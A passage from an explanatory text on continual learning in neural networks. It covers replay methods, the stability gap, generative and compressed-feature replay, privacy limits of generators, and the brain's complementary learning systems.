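1. Record the current network's outputs for the old classes on all the new images and the exemplars.
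2. Train on the new images and the exemplars together. One part of the loss teaches the new classes, and a distillation part keeps the outputs for the old classes close to the recorded ones.
3. Shorten each old class's list of exemplars to make room, removing images from the end.
4. Choose exemplars for each new class one at a time, always adding the image that brings the average features of the chosen ones closest to the average of the whole class.

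Suppose a class has four images, and a single feature takes the values 1, 3, 6 and 10 across them, with an average of 5. The method first picks the image at 6, the closest to 5. It then picks the image at 3, because 6 and 3 average 4.5, and no other image would bring the average closer to 5. The most useful exemplars therefore come first, and the method can later drop the last ones without accessing the old data again.

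iCaRL classifies a new image by averaging the features of each class's exemplars and picking the class whose average is nearest to the image's features. It does not use the network's output layer for this. Output weights for old classes go out of date when the features change, but the averages can be recomputed with the current network at any time. This method also avoids the output layer's bias towards recent classes.

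Rebuffi and colleagues switched off parts of the method to find out what each contributes. They used CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars and averaged the accuracy over all stages of training.

| Version | 2 new classes at a time | 10 at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Output layer instead of class averages | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| No distillation | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
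| Neither, only replay of the exemplars | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Distillation only, no exemplars | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |

The stored images mattered most when classes arrived in small groups. Distillation helped with larger groups, but with two classes at a time it did not help, and it seriously reduced accuracy when combined with the ordinary output layer. The choice of exemplars seems good enough, because computing the class averages from all the training images instead raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5% with ten classes at a time.

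### Stored examples as a constraint

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed instead of direct training, uses the buffer to check each step. Let g be the gradient on the new examples and g_k the gradient on the stored examples of old task k. If the dot product g · g_k is negative, a small step on the new task would raise the loss on task k. GEM then replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies

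g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

The loss on old tasks may still fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, each seen once, GEM reached 86% accuracy with a backward transfer of +5 points, while EWC reached 55% with −19 points.

Finding g̃ is slow. At every step, GEM needs a separate gradient for each old task and has to solve an optimization problem with one variable per old task. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all the constraints with a single one. Their averaged version computes one gradient, g_ref, on a random batch from the whole buffer. If g · g_ref is negative, it uses

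g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

which removes the part of g that points against g_ref. In the two-weight example, A's gradient is zero at the start, so the first step on B goes ahead unchanged and leads to (0.9, 1). There, g is (0.9, 0) and g_ref is (−0.1, −0.1). The dot product is −0.09, and the formula turns g into (0.45, −0.45). The step now lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount, so the output on A stays at 1.9. Training ends at (0, 1.9). The constraint prevents further damage but never repairs the damage of the first step, whereas replay continues to train on A and reaches (0, 2).

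The averaged version's single constraint also gives weaker guarantees than GEM, because it allows a step that harms one old task if others gain enough. GEM may block such a step even if it would lower the average loss.

### Storing the network's outputs

A network's outputs carry more information than a label, because they also show which other classes an image resembles. Dark experience replay, the method of Buzzega and colleagues, stores these outputs, taken before softmax, along with each image. While training on new data, it adds a penalty for departing from them:

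L = L_new + α × average of ‖z − h(x)‖²

Here x is a stored image, z the outputs stored with it, h(x) the network's current outputs, and α the strength of the penalty. Learning without forgetting uses a similar loss, but on new images instead of stored ones. Reservoir sampling picks which images to store, so the method needs no signal that a task has ended. The stored outputs may be poor, for instance if they were saved just after a sudden change in the data, so a second version also trains on the true labels of the stored images.

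Buzzega and colleagues compared the main replay methods on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with 50 passes through each task's data. The table gives final accuracy in the class-incremental setting. An unprotected network reached 19.6%, and one trained on all the tasks jointly reached 92.2%.

| Method | 200 stored images | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain experience replay | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% |
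| iCaRL | 49.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| GEM | 25.5% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Averaged GEM | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| Dark experience replay | 61.9% | 70.5% | 83.8% |
| Dark experience replay with labels | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% |

Stored outputs helped most when the buffer was small. The constraint methods barely improved on no protection, even when the buffer held ten percent of all the training images, probably because they make too little use of it. In the rotated-digit experiments, plain replay fit the stored examples perfectly, but averaged GEM did not. The two dark replay methods also ended in flatter minima, where random changes to the weights do less harm. This agrees with the earlier finding that the curvature of the old task's loss governs forgetting.

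### Choosing what to replay

A training step has room for only a few stored examples, and many of them may not need it. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, pick the ones that the next step would damage most:

1. Work out the weights that a step on the new batch alone would produce, without keeping them.
2. Draw a random set of candidates from the buffer, for example 50.
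3. Compute each candidate's loss with the present weights and with the trial weights.
4. Replay the candidates whose loss would rise most, together with the new batch.

The method replays a candidate whose loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 rather than one whose loss would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, although the second has the higher loss. In practice it tends to select old images that share features with the new ones but have different labels, such as 4s and 7s that resemble the 9s the network is learning. Forgetting is worst at this moderate level of similarity. The method requires an extra trial step and two evaluations of every candidate.

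Other researchers work on choosing which examples to store in the buffer. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) selects images that cover the data well according to several sets of features at once, some learned with labels and some without.

### Replay in reinforcement learning

The term "experience replay" comes from reinforcement learning, where Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 so that a learner could use each experience more than once. The learner stores each observation, the action it took, the reward that followed and the next observation, and later trains on these records as if the events were happening again.

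Replay became widely known through deep Q-networks, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013 and 2015. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each possible action. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a batch of them would train the network on only one situation. Training on random batches from a large store of past play breaks up these correlations. But the store holds only the most recent frames, so if the system moves on to another game, it eventually loses all frames of the old one, and replay no longer protects against forgetting that game.

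Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, used replay specifically against forgetting between tasks. Their method, CLEAR, trains on a mixture of new and old experience. An earlier version of the network chose the actions in the old experience, so CLEAR corrects for this by weighting each one by the ratio of its present probability to its probability at the time, up to a maximum. If the network now chooses an action 10% of the time but used to choose it 40% of the time, the weight is ¼. Two further losses, applied only to old experience, keep the network's action probabilities and reward estimates close to the recorded ones. Dark experience replay uses much the same idea.

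*ARROW* (2026) counts CLEAR among the best methods for agents that do not learn a model of their environment, but notes that storing complete histories takes a lot of memory. Several designs therefore change which experiences the buffer discards. One keeps a sample that matches the distribution of all past experience. Another, for environments that change in one place, removes only old records that resemble the newest observations.

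Forgetting can also slow learning within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning can lose rare successful solutions before they have properly learned them. Replaying those solutions sped up early learning and allowed higher learning rates.

### Training on the buffer alone

In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested how much a method that keeps a buffer gains from the rest of the stream. Their method, also called GDumb, makes no attempt at continual learning. It fills a buffer with equal numbers of images per class and, when someone needs predictions, trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. The table compares GDumb with other methods on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting, where the other methods see each new image once.

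| Stored images | Plain replay | Most interfered examples | iCaRL | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5% | 29.8% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 500 | 33.1% | 40.0% | 33.7% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 41.3% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 61.3% |

Choosing the most interfered examples worked better than random replay, but GDumb beat both by a wide margin. GDumb also trained faster, taking 60 seconds compared with 449 for averaged GEM and 5,238 for GEM in a similar test on a faster processor. The other methods had access to the same kind of buffer and thousands of further images, yet they did worse than a network that never saw those images.

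The objection holds mainly where each image can be used only once. GDumb passes over its buffer many times and uses strong data augmentation, so part of its lead comes from better training. When the other methods can also make many passes through each task, they beat GDumb. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb averaged 45.2% accuracy, iCaRL 58.8%, and a method that corrects the output layer's bias 63.8%. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, plain replay reached 57.7% and dark experience replay with labels 72.7%, compared with 45.8% for GDumb, though the training recipes differed. GDumb also did worse than replay with a tiny buffer when the methods were told which task each image came from, reaching 60.3% compared with 68.5%.

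Many small updates are a harder test for continual methods. When a network started with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then learned 50 more one by one, GDumb averaged 58.4% and iCaRL 44.2%. The best version of PODNet, which was designed for long sequences, reached 61.4%. GDumb is a useful baseline because a replay method that fails to beat it is gaining nothing from the data it didn't store. It is awkward to use in a running system, though, because if the buffer has changed, it has to train a new network before making predictions.

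### The stability gap

Most studies measure accuracy only at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange and colleagues (2022) measured it throughout training and found that networks trained with replay forget severely in the first few steps of a new task, then recover. They call this temporary drop the stability gap.

In their explanation, each training step combines a gradient from the stored examples with one from the new examples. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero. The new examples have a high loss and a large gradient, which at first determines almost the whole step. The gradient from the stored examples grows only once performance on the old task has dropped.

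The two-weight network has a stability gap too, even with A's complete data in every batch. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on L_A + L_B goes as follows:

| Steps | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1.94 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The total loss falls at every step, but the loss on A rises for the first eight. A larger buffer can't prevent this, since the buffer is already perfect. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* reports the same for real networks that replay all old data. It concludes that a better approximation of the joint loss is not enough and that methods should also address the route the optimizer takes to the minimum, for instance by combining replay with gradient projection. This combination takes the two-weight network to (0, 2) without raising the loss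 on A.

According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), researchers have found the stability gap in task-, domain- and class-incremental image tests and in the continued pretraining of language models. *Chunking* (2023) split a single dataset into ten random parts and trained on them in turn. Accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new parts in nearly every run, although the data distribution never changed. In November 2026, *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, showed that the gap also occurs in reinforcement learning. Performance on earlier tasks fell substantially, then recovered partly or fully.

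A temporary drop in performance is a real failure for a system that has to act while it learns, and the usual measures of forgetting do not detect it. A system that retrains offline before returning to use needs only some extra training to recover.

One remedy is to introduce the new task gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives each example its own weight in the loss. If replay has a target weight of 0.3, the weight of new-task examples rises from 0 to 0.7. When an example of the current task enters the buffer, its weight falls slowly from 0.7 to 0.3. This reduced the drop substantially compared with an abrupt switch. It gives the replay gradient time to respond before the new task has changed the network's parameters very much.

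### When replay does harm

Replaying part of an old task can increase forgetting of the whole task. Adding a third weight to the two-weight network is enough to show this. Task A has two examples, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1), and both have target 2. Task B has one example, with input (1, 0, 0) and target 0. Training on B starts from the weights (1, 1, 0), which solve A exactly.

| Examples of A in the buffer | Weights after training on B | Loss on first example | Loss on second example | Total loss on A |
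|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | (0, 2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, w1 falls to zero and only the first example's output becomes wrong. Replaying that example corrects its output by raising w2, but the second example depends on w2 twice as strongly, so its output goes from 2 to 4. Training doesn't correct this error because the second example isn't in the buffer, and the total loss on A is four times what it is without replay. Replaying both examples removes all the error, so forgetting can first rise and then fall as the buffer grows.

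The example shows only that harm is possible. In the image tests above, plain replay of random examples always did better than no replay, but storing more data does not help every method. Buzzega and colleagues also tested function distance regularization, which matches stored outputs as dark experience replay does but records them only at the end of each task. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting fell from 30.9% with 200 stored images to 19.7% with 5,120, no better than an unprotected network. The researchers suggest that the drop is linked to the unusually sharp minimum the method reached.

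The order of tasks can still matter when a network replays all its old data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network that trains on all old data at every stage. Its tasks differ in how strongly the signal stands out from the noise. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first makes the others easier to learn and can help prevent forgetting.

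A large buffer can also make a network slower to learn new material. In tests on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that abundant stored data greatly reduces forgetting but lowers plasticity. Old examples dominate the loss, and the network tends to reuse its existing units for the new task instead of changing them. A network with spare capacity can avoid this problem. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model can learn new material without forgetting as long as the loss includes past data.

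How much data to keep then depends largely on how much a developer can store. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) tested plain replay on a stream that delivered five new images at a time, with only 100 training images per class. Buffers of 20, 50 and 80 images gave final accuracies of 80.7%, 83.3% and 88.2%, compared with 71.7%, 75.0% and 76.0% for buffers about a tenth of those sizes. Replay with the largest buffer scored slightly higher than the specialized method the paper introduces (87.4%), but that buffer held nearly as many images as the whole training set for one class.

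## Replaying generated examples and stored features

Replay needs old examples, which a developer may lack the space or the permission to keep. The developer may also have to delete private records after a set time or when the people they describe ask. In these cases, the developer can replay imitations of the old data or store something much smaller than the examples.

### Pseudo-rehearsal

Robins proposed the simplest kind of imitation in 1995 and called it pseudo-rehearsal:

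1. Before training on the new task, feed random inputs to the old network.
2. Record its answer to each one.
3. Train on these pairs together with the new data.

The network's recorded answers sample the function it has learned, even though the inputs themselves are meaningless. *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021) reports that replaying these inputs with their recorded answers partly prevented forgetting in Robins's experiments.

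The two-weight network shows the limits of random inputs. Training on A ended at the weights (1, 1). Suppose each random input is a pair of independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over many such inputs, half the squared departure from the recorded answers is

½ [(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²]

This is the same as the diagonal EWC penalty with λ = 1, so training on B ends at the same compromise, (0.5, 1). Replaying noise preserves the network's outputs in every input direction, including directions that A never used. Replaying A's real input, (1, 1), would instead lead to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

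The mismatch is much worse with images, because random pixels look nothing like photographs. *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* gives this as the reason pseudo-rehearsal with noise fails in deep image networks. Learning without forgetting uses the new task's images instead of noise, but these may not resemble the old ones either.

### A generator and a solver

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, trained a second network to imitate the old images. Their system pairs this generator with a solver, the network that performs the tasks. The generator trains against a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and it improves by producing images that the discriminator takes for real. For each new task, the method goes through these steps:

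1. Keep a copy of the generator and the solver as they were after the previous task.
2. Generate images with the old generator and label them with the old solver's answers.
3. Train the generator on a mixture of new and generated images, so that it learns to imitate both.
4. Train the solver on the same mixture, with the labels.
5. Discard the new task's data and the old copies.

The solver's loss is a weighted sum of the losses on new and generated examples, as in ordinary replay. The new examples often get a weight of 1/i on the ith task. If the generator matched the old data perfectly, this would amount to joint training, apart from any errors in the old solver's labels.

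Shin and colleagues compared replaying generated images with replaying real images from earlier tasks and random noise. On permuted MNIST, generative replay kept almost full performance on every task, while noise did not help. They also trained a network on handwritten digits and then on photographs of house numbers, and in the reverse order. Generated images protected the first task as well as real ones did, but accuracy on the second task was slightly lower than without replay.

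On Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, generative replay again came close to replay of real images. Replaying noise failed here because, although its labels kept the old digits among the network's possible answers, the noise did not show what those digits look like. When Shin and colleagues split the house numbers by class in the same way, generative replay lost some accuracy. They say the method's main defect is that it depends on the quality of the generator.

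For digits, replay can work even when the generated images are poor. van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, shrank the generator's hidden layers to 10 units each. The digits it produced were visibly worse, but the solver's accuracy fell only moderately. Replaying even one generated digit for every 128 new ones gave better class-incremental results than any of the methods without replay.

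Their explanation is that keeping a skill is easier than learning it. To test this, they reset the solver to random weights before each task, so it had to relearn all the old digits from the generated ones. A few images, or poor ones, were then no longer enough.

### How errors build up

The generator also trains on the tasks in sequence. By the fifth task, its images of the first task come from a chain of generators, and only the first generator trained on real images of that task. Small errors can compound along this chain. If each generator made 2% of a class's remaining usable images unrecognizable, about 90% would still be usable after five rounds, 67% after twenty and 36% after fifty.

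Shin and colleagues tested a short chain of generators and solvers on the full set of MNIST digits. The first solver, trained on real digits, reached 98.81% accuracy. Four more solvers, each trained from scratch on the output of the previous generator and solver, reached 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56%. This small loss is weak evidence of how replay performs over longer sequences. When van de Ven and colleagues trained on 100 versions of permuted MNIST, generative replay did better than synaptic intelligence for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about fifteen.

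*Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition* (2019) gives more direct evidence that repeated copying is the cause. It compares a model that replays all its generated samples with one that filters out the ambiguous samples. Over five class-incremental steps, accuracy fell faster without the filter. The difference in accuracy was smaller at the start, before either model had trained on its own output.

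Keeping a separate, frozen generator for each task avoids repeated copying, but storage then grows with every task. *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) uses a compromise for predicting delays in mobile networks. It keeps a fixed set of generators and retrains only one per task.

Errors can also start with a task that the system never learned well. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) studies this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A poorly learned task leads to poor generated examples, and training on these damages later stages. The paper replaces the generated inputs with compact summaries of each class. These summaries can also be inaccurate, but the system does not repeatedly generate new training images from them.

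From the start, photographs were much harder for generative replay than digits. In the 2020 tests by van de Ven and colleagues, ordinary generative replay on ten CIFAR-100 tasks did worse than no protection, even when the network was given the identity of the task. In the later comparison across three settings, it did better when the task was given, but still failed when the network had to choose among all classes. The generated photographs were too poor. *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) points out that image generators need large numbers of training images, which a continual learner rarely has. Better generators existed, but they took a lot of computation to train and run, and training them on one task after another was also a hard problem.

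### Generating hidden features

Van de Ven and colleagues avoided this problem by generating hidden-layer features instead of pixels. They trained the early layers of their network on CIFAR-10 and then froze them. The later layers learned CIFAR-100 from the features of real images mixed with generated features of old classes.

The generator is a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input to 100 numbers. Feeding suitably chosen random numbers into its decoder, the half that rebuilds the input, produces new features. The method makes four further changes:

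- The classifier shares its layers with the compressing half of the autoencoder, so there is no need for a separate generator network.
- Each class has its own region among the 100 numbers, so the system can generate features for a chosen class.
- A different random set of decoder units is switched off for each class, which reduces interference between classes. Classifying a new image does not use the decoder, so nobody has to name the task.
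- Each generated example carries the old network's probabilities for all classes, so an ambiguous one does not get a definite label.

The method did better than synaptic intelligence on 100 versions of permuted MNIST, where it generates pixels because the network has no early image layers. The two combined reached 90.4% accuracy there and 34.4% on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. The CIFAR-100 result is fairly close to the 37.6% that stored replay reached in the later comparison, but far below joint training.

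Generating features instead of pixels contributed most to the improvement, but no single change was enough. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that synaptic intelligence improves the result further because it protects the network's weights while replay protects its outputs, so each can make up for some of the other's errors.

### Storing compressed features

REMIND, a method introduced by Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019), in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, stores the features of real images in compressed form and needs no generator. In their main test, the network learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

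1. Train the whole network on the first 100 classes, then freeze the early layers.
2. Pass each new image through the frozen layers and compress the resulting features.
3. Rebuild 50 randomly chosen examples from the buffer and train the later layers on them together with the new one.
4. Add the new example to the buffer. If the buffer is full, delete a random example from the largest class.

The compression, called product quantization, cuts a long list of numbers into short pieces and stores each piece as the index of the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the features are (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6). If entry 7 in the codebook for the first two numbers is (1, 0), and entry 3 in the codebook for the last two is (0.5, 0.5), the buffer stores only "7, 3". For replay, REMIND looks up these entries and rebuilds (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5). It uses 32 codebooks with 256 entries each, so each index takes one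 byte.

A compressed example takes up about 1,570 bytes and a raw image 150,528, so a 1.51-gigabyte buffer can hold either 10,000 raw images or 959,665 compressed examples, which is about three quarters of the training set.

The images arrived one at a time, and each appeared only once. The scores below are average accuracies over all stages of learning, given as a share of the accuracy of a network trained offline on all the data.

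| Method | Buffer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the later layers | None | 0.288 |
| iCaRL | 1.51 GB of raw images | 0.306 |
| Best method with raw images | 1.51 GB of raw images | 0.614 |
| REMIND with a single codebook | 0.12 GB | 0.778 |
| REMIND | 1.51 GB | 0.855 |
| REMIND without compression | 24.08 GB | 0.868 |
| Offline training, later layers only | – | 0.929 |
| Offline training, all layers | – | 1.000 |

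Compression cut storage to a sixteenth with very little loss of accuracy. The comparison with iCaRL is less informative, because iCaRL and the other raw-image methods were designed to make many passes through each group of classes. When Hayes and colleagues allowed multiple passes, the best of these methods outperformed REMIND by 1.9%, though one leading method took 65 hours to train and REMIND took less than 12.

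*Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) objects that REMIND keeps about a million past examples while iCaRL keeps 10,000, and that any method could use REMIND's compression. Both buffers take up the same space, so the number of examples is a weak objection if the concern is storage, but it matters a great deal if the concern is how many people's data the system retains.

Compressed features also suit small devices. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the same approach to detecting anomalies in images.

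### What frozen early layers cost

Stored features are useful only as long as the layers that produced them stay the same. If those early layers changed, a new picture of a sparrow would produce different features from those stored for earlier sparrows, and replay would train the later layers on inputs they no longer receive.

The REMIND results give a rough estimate of how much freezing the early layers lowers the score. Training only the later layers gave a score of 0.929, a loss of 0.071, even with all the data available offline. Compression accounts for another 0.013, and learning the images in sequence accounts for the remaining 0.061, slightly less than the loss from freezing.

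Freezing early layers lowers accuracy less when their initial training covers the later data well. The frozen layers in the ImageNet test had learned from only 100 classes. In another test, Hayes and colleagues started with a network trained on all of ImageNet and used video frames of objects in ten classes. Training only the later layers offline scored at least 0.984, and REMIND scored at least 0.978. Ramasesh and colleagues found that early layers change little between tasks, which also suggests that freezing them is often harmless. But van de Ven and colleagues expect frozen layers to make it harder to learn images that don't resemble natural photographs, and sound or text would need different early layers.

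### Diffusion models as generators

Diffusion models produce far better photographic images than the generators of 2017. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the model learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

Better images did not stop errors from building up. In *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on five tasks from Fashion-MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, each with two classes. With ordinary generative replay, images of the earlier classes steadily lost detail. A T-shirt, for example, kept its outline but lost its finer detail.

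Part of the problem was speed, because a standard diffusion model may need 1,000 steps per image, too many when replay requires fresh images at every training step. Masip and colleagues used a faster procedure with 2 steps for the clothing and 10 for the photographs, which gives blurrier images. The new model learned to reproduce this blur, and the next model then learned it from the new model's images.

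Their remedy, generative distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's noise predictions instead of the noise actually added to the generated images. On the ith task, the loss is

L = (1/i) ‖ε − ε_new(x)‖² + (1 − 1/i) λ ‖ε_old(x′) − ε_new(x′)‖²

Here x is a new image with noise ε added, x′ is a generated image with noise added, ε_old and ε_new are the two models' noise predictions, and λ balances the two parts. The new model learns how the old one removes noise at every stage, so flaws in the finished image matter less. The method greatly reduced the loss of quality and required only one extra prediction by the old model per training step. Masip and colleagues also found that distillation worked on inputs of varying quality, including pure noise, which is close to Robins's original idea.

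### Language models that write their own rehearsal text

A language model can generate its own rehearsal material without a second network. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) tested this in *Discovery by Dreaming* with a system called DREAMS. It uses earlier training examples to write paraphrases, counterfactuals (plausible alternative answers with different reasoning) and edge cases (ambiguous or deliberately awkward examples). The researchers mixed this text into the training of low-rank modules added to existing language models.

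Within a single domain, the synthetic text had no detectable effect. The largest drop was 1.8 points, with an uncertainty of ±4.4, so the test could have missed a small benefit. In the two-domain test, the model learned the domains one after the other, and the synthetic text linked material across them. The table shows the change in overall score relative to training without synthetic text, for modules of two ranks.

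| Model | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.17 ± 3.06 | +5.64 ± 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.10 ± 1.24 | −0.72 ± 1.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | +0.62 ± 2.96 | −0.92 ± 2.17 |

Only the smallest model at the higher rank clearly improved, and it did so in all five runs. The gain fell to 3.54 points when a different language model judged the answers, and to 1.74 when Zahn and colleagues paired the material from the two domains at random. It disappeared when they trained for twice as long. In further tests at rank 256, the synthetic text helped Qwen-2.5-7B in all nine comparisons and harmed Mistral-7B in all nine, by 4.29 points on average.

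The score most relevant to forgetting is retention, the recall of material like the training data. Even in the successful case it rose by only 2.40 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the overall gain came from tasks that required combining the two domains. Zahn and colleagues conclude that such rehearsal is mainly useful for making new connections. They also retract much larger gains from earlier single runs. DREAMS therefore gives little reason so far to rely on self-written text to prevent forgetting.

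### Does a generator protect privacy?

Shin and colleagues recommend generative replay where privacy matters, since it does not reuse real data from earlier tasks. But they did not test whether the generator copies its training images, and nothing in its training prevents this. The discriminator could not distinguish exact copies from the real images, and such copies would be ideal for replay, but they would provide no privacy.

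Protecting privacy conflicts most with preventing forgetting when a case is rare. Suppose only one patient in a hospital's data has a certain condition. If the generator reproduces that patient's scan, it reveals private data, but if it doesn't, the solver may forget the condition.

One person's images are also harder to delete from a generator than from a buffer. A developer can remove them from a buffer, although the trained network keeps whatever it learned from them. A generator does not store the images separately, and retraining it without them requires the rest of the original data, which the developer has discarded. Later generators learn from its output and may retain traces of the same images.

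Storing features or synthetic text doesn't guarantee privacy either. REMIND allows single examples to be deleted, but its buffer holds a compressed record of most of the training set, and someone might be able to recover recognizable images from it. Generated features are hard to turn back into images, which also makes copies harder to detect. The paraphrases in DREAMS preserve the content of the original conversations, so they can repeat names and private facts. A developer who relies on generated data for privacy should at least compare it with the originals before deleting them.

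## The theory of complementary learning systems in the brain

The brain also stores knowledge in connections between neurons, yet people rarely lose old knowledge abruptly when they learn something new. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this by dividing learning between two brain regions. The hippocampus, a small structure deep inside the brain, stores single experiences quickly. It later reactivates them many times, and each time the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, adjusts its connections a little. The theory combines evidence from amnesia with lessons from the failure of McCloskey and Cohen's networks, and it builds on ideas that David Marr published in 1971.

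### Why older memories survive

The best-known evidence comes from a patient called HM, whose surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. According to a 1957 report, HM could no longer remember new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn skills over many sessions, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. Their loss of earlier memories is usually worst for the period just before the damage, and in some severe cases it reaches back 15 years or more.

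Consolidation is the gradual build-up of a memory outside the hippocampus. Kim and Fanselow tested for it in 1992 with rats that had received electric shocks in an unfamiliar cage. They removed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days after the shocks and returned each rat to the cage a week after surgery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the cage. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear they showed, so a memory must have built up outside the hippocampus during the delay. This result contradicts an explanation without any transfer between brain areas, in which the brain makes two copies of each memory at the start and the copy in the hippocampus simply fades faster. In that case, rats without a hippocampus should remember old events no better than recent ones.

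### Why the neocortex has to learn slowly

McClelland and colleagues asked why the neocortex needs a hippocampus if it ends up holding the memory itself, and why the transfer takes so long. They looked for the answer in a small network designed by David Rumelhart. The network receives the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and has to activate the right answers, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". It learns about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, using the same hidden units for all of them.

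After 200 passes through the facts, the network could distinguish plants from animals but not yet trees from flowers or birds from fish. After 500 passes it could make those distinctions too. The researchers then added a sparrow. They taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, and mixed this training with the old facts. The network's hidden pattern for the sparrow was close to those for the robin and canary, so it also correctly answered questions about other properties that the known birds share.

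This kind of generalization requires overlapping patterns, and finding the right overlaps requires small steps. The simplest case is a single weight w that tracks the average of some quantity x, such as how strongly two features occur together:

w ← w + ε(x − w)

If the learning rate ε is 1, w reflects only the latest experience. If the experiences are independent, w eventually becomes as accurate as an average over 19 of them when ε is 0.1, and over 199 when ε is 0.01. Small steps also help in a network with several layers because the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes would interfere with each other.

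### The penguin simulation

To see what fast learning would do, McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. They compared two training schedules with the same learning rate. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved training, it saw them mixed with all the old facts.

Focused training taught the network about the penguin much faster, but it damaged the old knowledge. The network came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything the penguin can, but its answers about the other birds became much worse. Interleaved training took many more presentations of the penguin, but the network eventually learned the same facts with only slight interference along the way.

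The penguin shares features with the other birds but needs different answers. Ramasesh and colleagues later found this kind of moderate similarity to be the most damaging in image networks. Giving every item its own units would prevent the damage, but then nothing the network learned about robins would carry over to sparrows. McClelland and colleagues conclude that one system cannot do both jobs well, so an animal needs a slow system with overlapping patterns to find general structure and a separate fast one to retain what it has experienced only once.

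They also simulated how the rats' memory of the shocks built up outside the hippocampus. A network rehearsed 20 random associations once per simulated day, plus a new one that represented the shock and was assumed to come from the hippocampus. The network's progress over 28 days stayed within the error bars of the rat data. This success is modest because the researchers tuned the learning rate to fit the data and did not model the hippocampus itself.

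### Pattern separation and pattern completion

A fast-learning store must keep similar experiences apart and retrieve a whole experience from a fragment. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, a 2016 update of the theory by Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, assigns these jobs to two parts of the hippocampus. The dentate gyrus performs pattern separation, selecting a distinct set of neurons for each experience even when experiences are similar. Area CA3 performs pattern completion. It strengthens the connections among the neurons active in an experience, so that some of these neurons can later activate the rest. An animal that once met a lion at a water hole can recall the lion when it sees the water hole again.

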